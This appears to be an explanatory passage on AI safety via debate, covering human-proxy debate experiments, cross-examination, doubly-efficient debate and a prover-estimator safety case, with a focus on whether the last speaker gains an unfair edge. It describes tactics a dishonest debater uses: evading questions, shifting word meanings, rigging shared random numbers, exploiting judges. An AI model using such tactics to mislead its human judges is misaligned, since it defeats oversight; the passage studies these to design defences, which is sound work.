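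In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe 2019 experiments at OpenAI in which people stood in for AI systems and debated physics questions. They worried that moving first or last might give a debater an advantage, so they had both debaters move simultaneously. They found that dishonest debaters could avoid questions and steer free-form debates away from the weak parts of their case.

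To prevent this, they made each round settle a dispute from the round before:

1. Both debaters support their positions with two to four short claims.
2. Both raise objections to the other's argument.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to its own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.

Whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate. In one example, the dishonest debater says there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest one says there are eight. They narrow the dispute to whether there are five or four primes up to 10, then to whether there are two or one between 5 and 10. A new argument on another subject is of little use by then, because the judge is deciding how many primes lie between 5 and 10. If the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the last objections still go unanswered, but they concern a claim small enough for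 the judge to check.

Speaking later can also let a dishonest debater see which part of its argument is under attack and then choose the most convenient meaning for its words. For example, if "between 5 and 10" includes 5, there are two primes in the range, but the debater has counted 5 twice, since it is also among the primes up to 5. If the range excludes 5, the only prime is 7. The debater would benefit from using the first meaning to defend its count for the range and the second to defend its total.

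Cross-examination lets the honest debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made the claim. This copy has not seen the attack, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. A debater can ask the question around ten times and show the judge whichever answer it likes, which helps it expose an opponent who answers inconsistently. Cross-examination doesn't change who speaks last, but it removes part of the benefit of having seen the opponent's move.

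Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several examples, but a dishonest debater might still defeat it by giving evasive answers or making an argument so long that neither side can find the flaw. They also suspect that the rules have no stable solution, because each debater needs its own copies to agree with one another while staying unpredictable to the opponent, which is a copy of the same model.

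### Letting the judge check the disputed step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes rules that make persuasion irrelevant in the last speech. "Doubly efficient" means that neither the honest debater nor the judge needs an impractical amount of computation. In the simplest protocol, as in the 2026 one described earlier, the judge checks only the step that Bob says is wrong. If that step is correct, Bob loses no matter how well he argues.

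In the mathematical model, both debaters send a message in every round without seeing the other's message for that round. When they need to take turns, one of them sends an empty message, so the model covers protocols with either simultaneous or sequential speaking.

The paper also covers steps on which people disagree. In its example, Alice reviews research on caffeine and learning and has to decide whether a study has a clear flaw. She gives the probability that a randomly chosen person would say it does, say 75%. The debaters generate a random number between 0 and 1, and Alice marks the study as flawed if the number is 0.75 or less. If Bob thinks her 75% is wrong, he can stop the debate there, and the judge then asks a sample of people. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%, and Bob wins if it isn't.

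Bob gains nothing by holding back an objection, because the judge checks only the step at which he stops the debate. If he notices a mistake in step five but waits until step fifty to stop the debate, the judge checks only step fifty.

Order matters more when the debaters generate the random number. Each contributes a number between 0 and 1, and the result is the fractional part of their sum. If Alice contributed 0.9 and Bob could see it, he could contribute 0.3 to make the result 0.2, or get any other result he wanted, so whoever went last would decide whether the study counted as flawed. The protocol prevents this through cross-examination, in which each number comes from a separate copy of a debater that has not seen the other number. For language models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest deleting the earlier messages from the text the model reads.

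The honest debater wins at least 60% of the time under this protocol, whatever the other debater does, and repeating the debate can raise that figure. But if small changes in people's opinions shift the final answer by no more than the same amount, the published formula requires about 20 million human judgements to check one disputed step. This number doesn't grow with the length of Alice's argument, and a tighter proof might reduce it. The protocol also requires each step to be one that a person could judge.

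### Do newer protocols address the last speech?

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a sketch of a debate safety case in May 2025. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting, here an AI company's own research. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, in which Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into smaller claims and Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The protocol is designed to stop Alice from winning with an argument whose flaw neither debater can find.

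The safety case's main argument and list of open problems don't discuss who speaks last or what a debater gains from a final turn. The roles determine part of the order, since Bob can't assign probabilities to claims Alice hasn't made yet. UK AISI cites a result about Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds, as weak evidence that training can find good strategies. It doesn't consider whether the responder has an unfair advantage.

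The protocol may help indirectly because it returns no answer when small errors could change the result. This rule should exclude questions like the odd-or-even one, where the last speaker could choose the judge's answer.

The safety case also assumes that human judgements contain no large systematic errors, and that debate reaches nearly the same answer as an impossibly long process in which judges hear every argument and counterargument. If judges favour the last speaker, both assumptions could be false. A developer using this safety case would therefore need separate evidence that speaking order doesn't affect verdicts.
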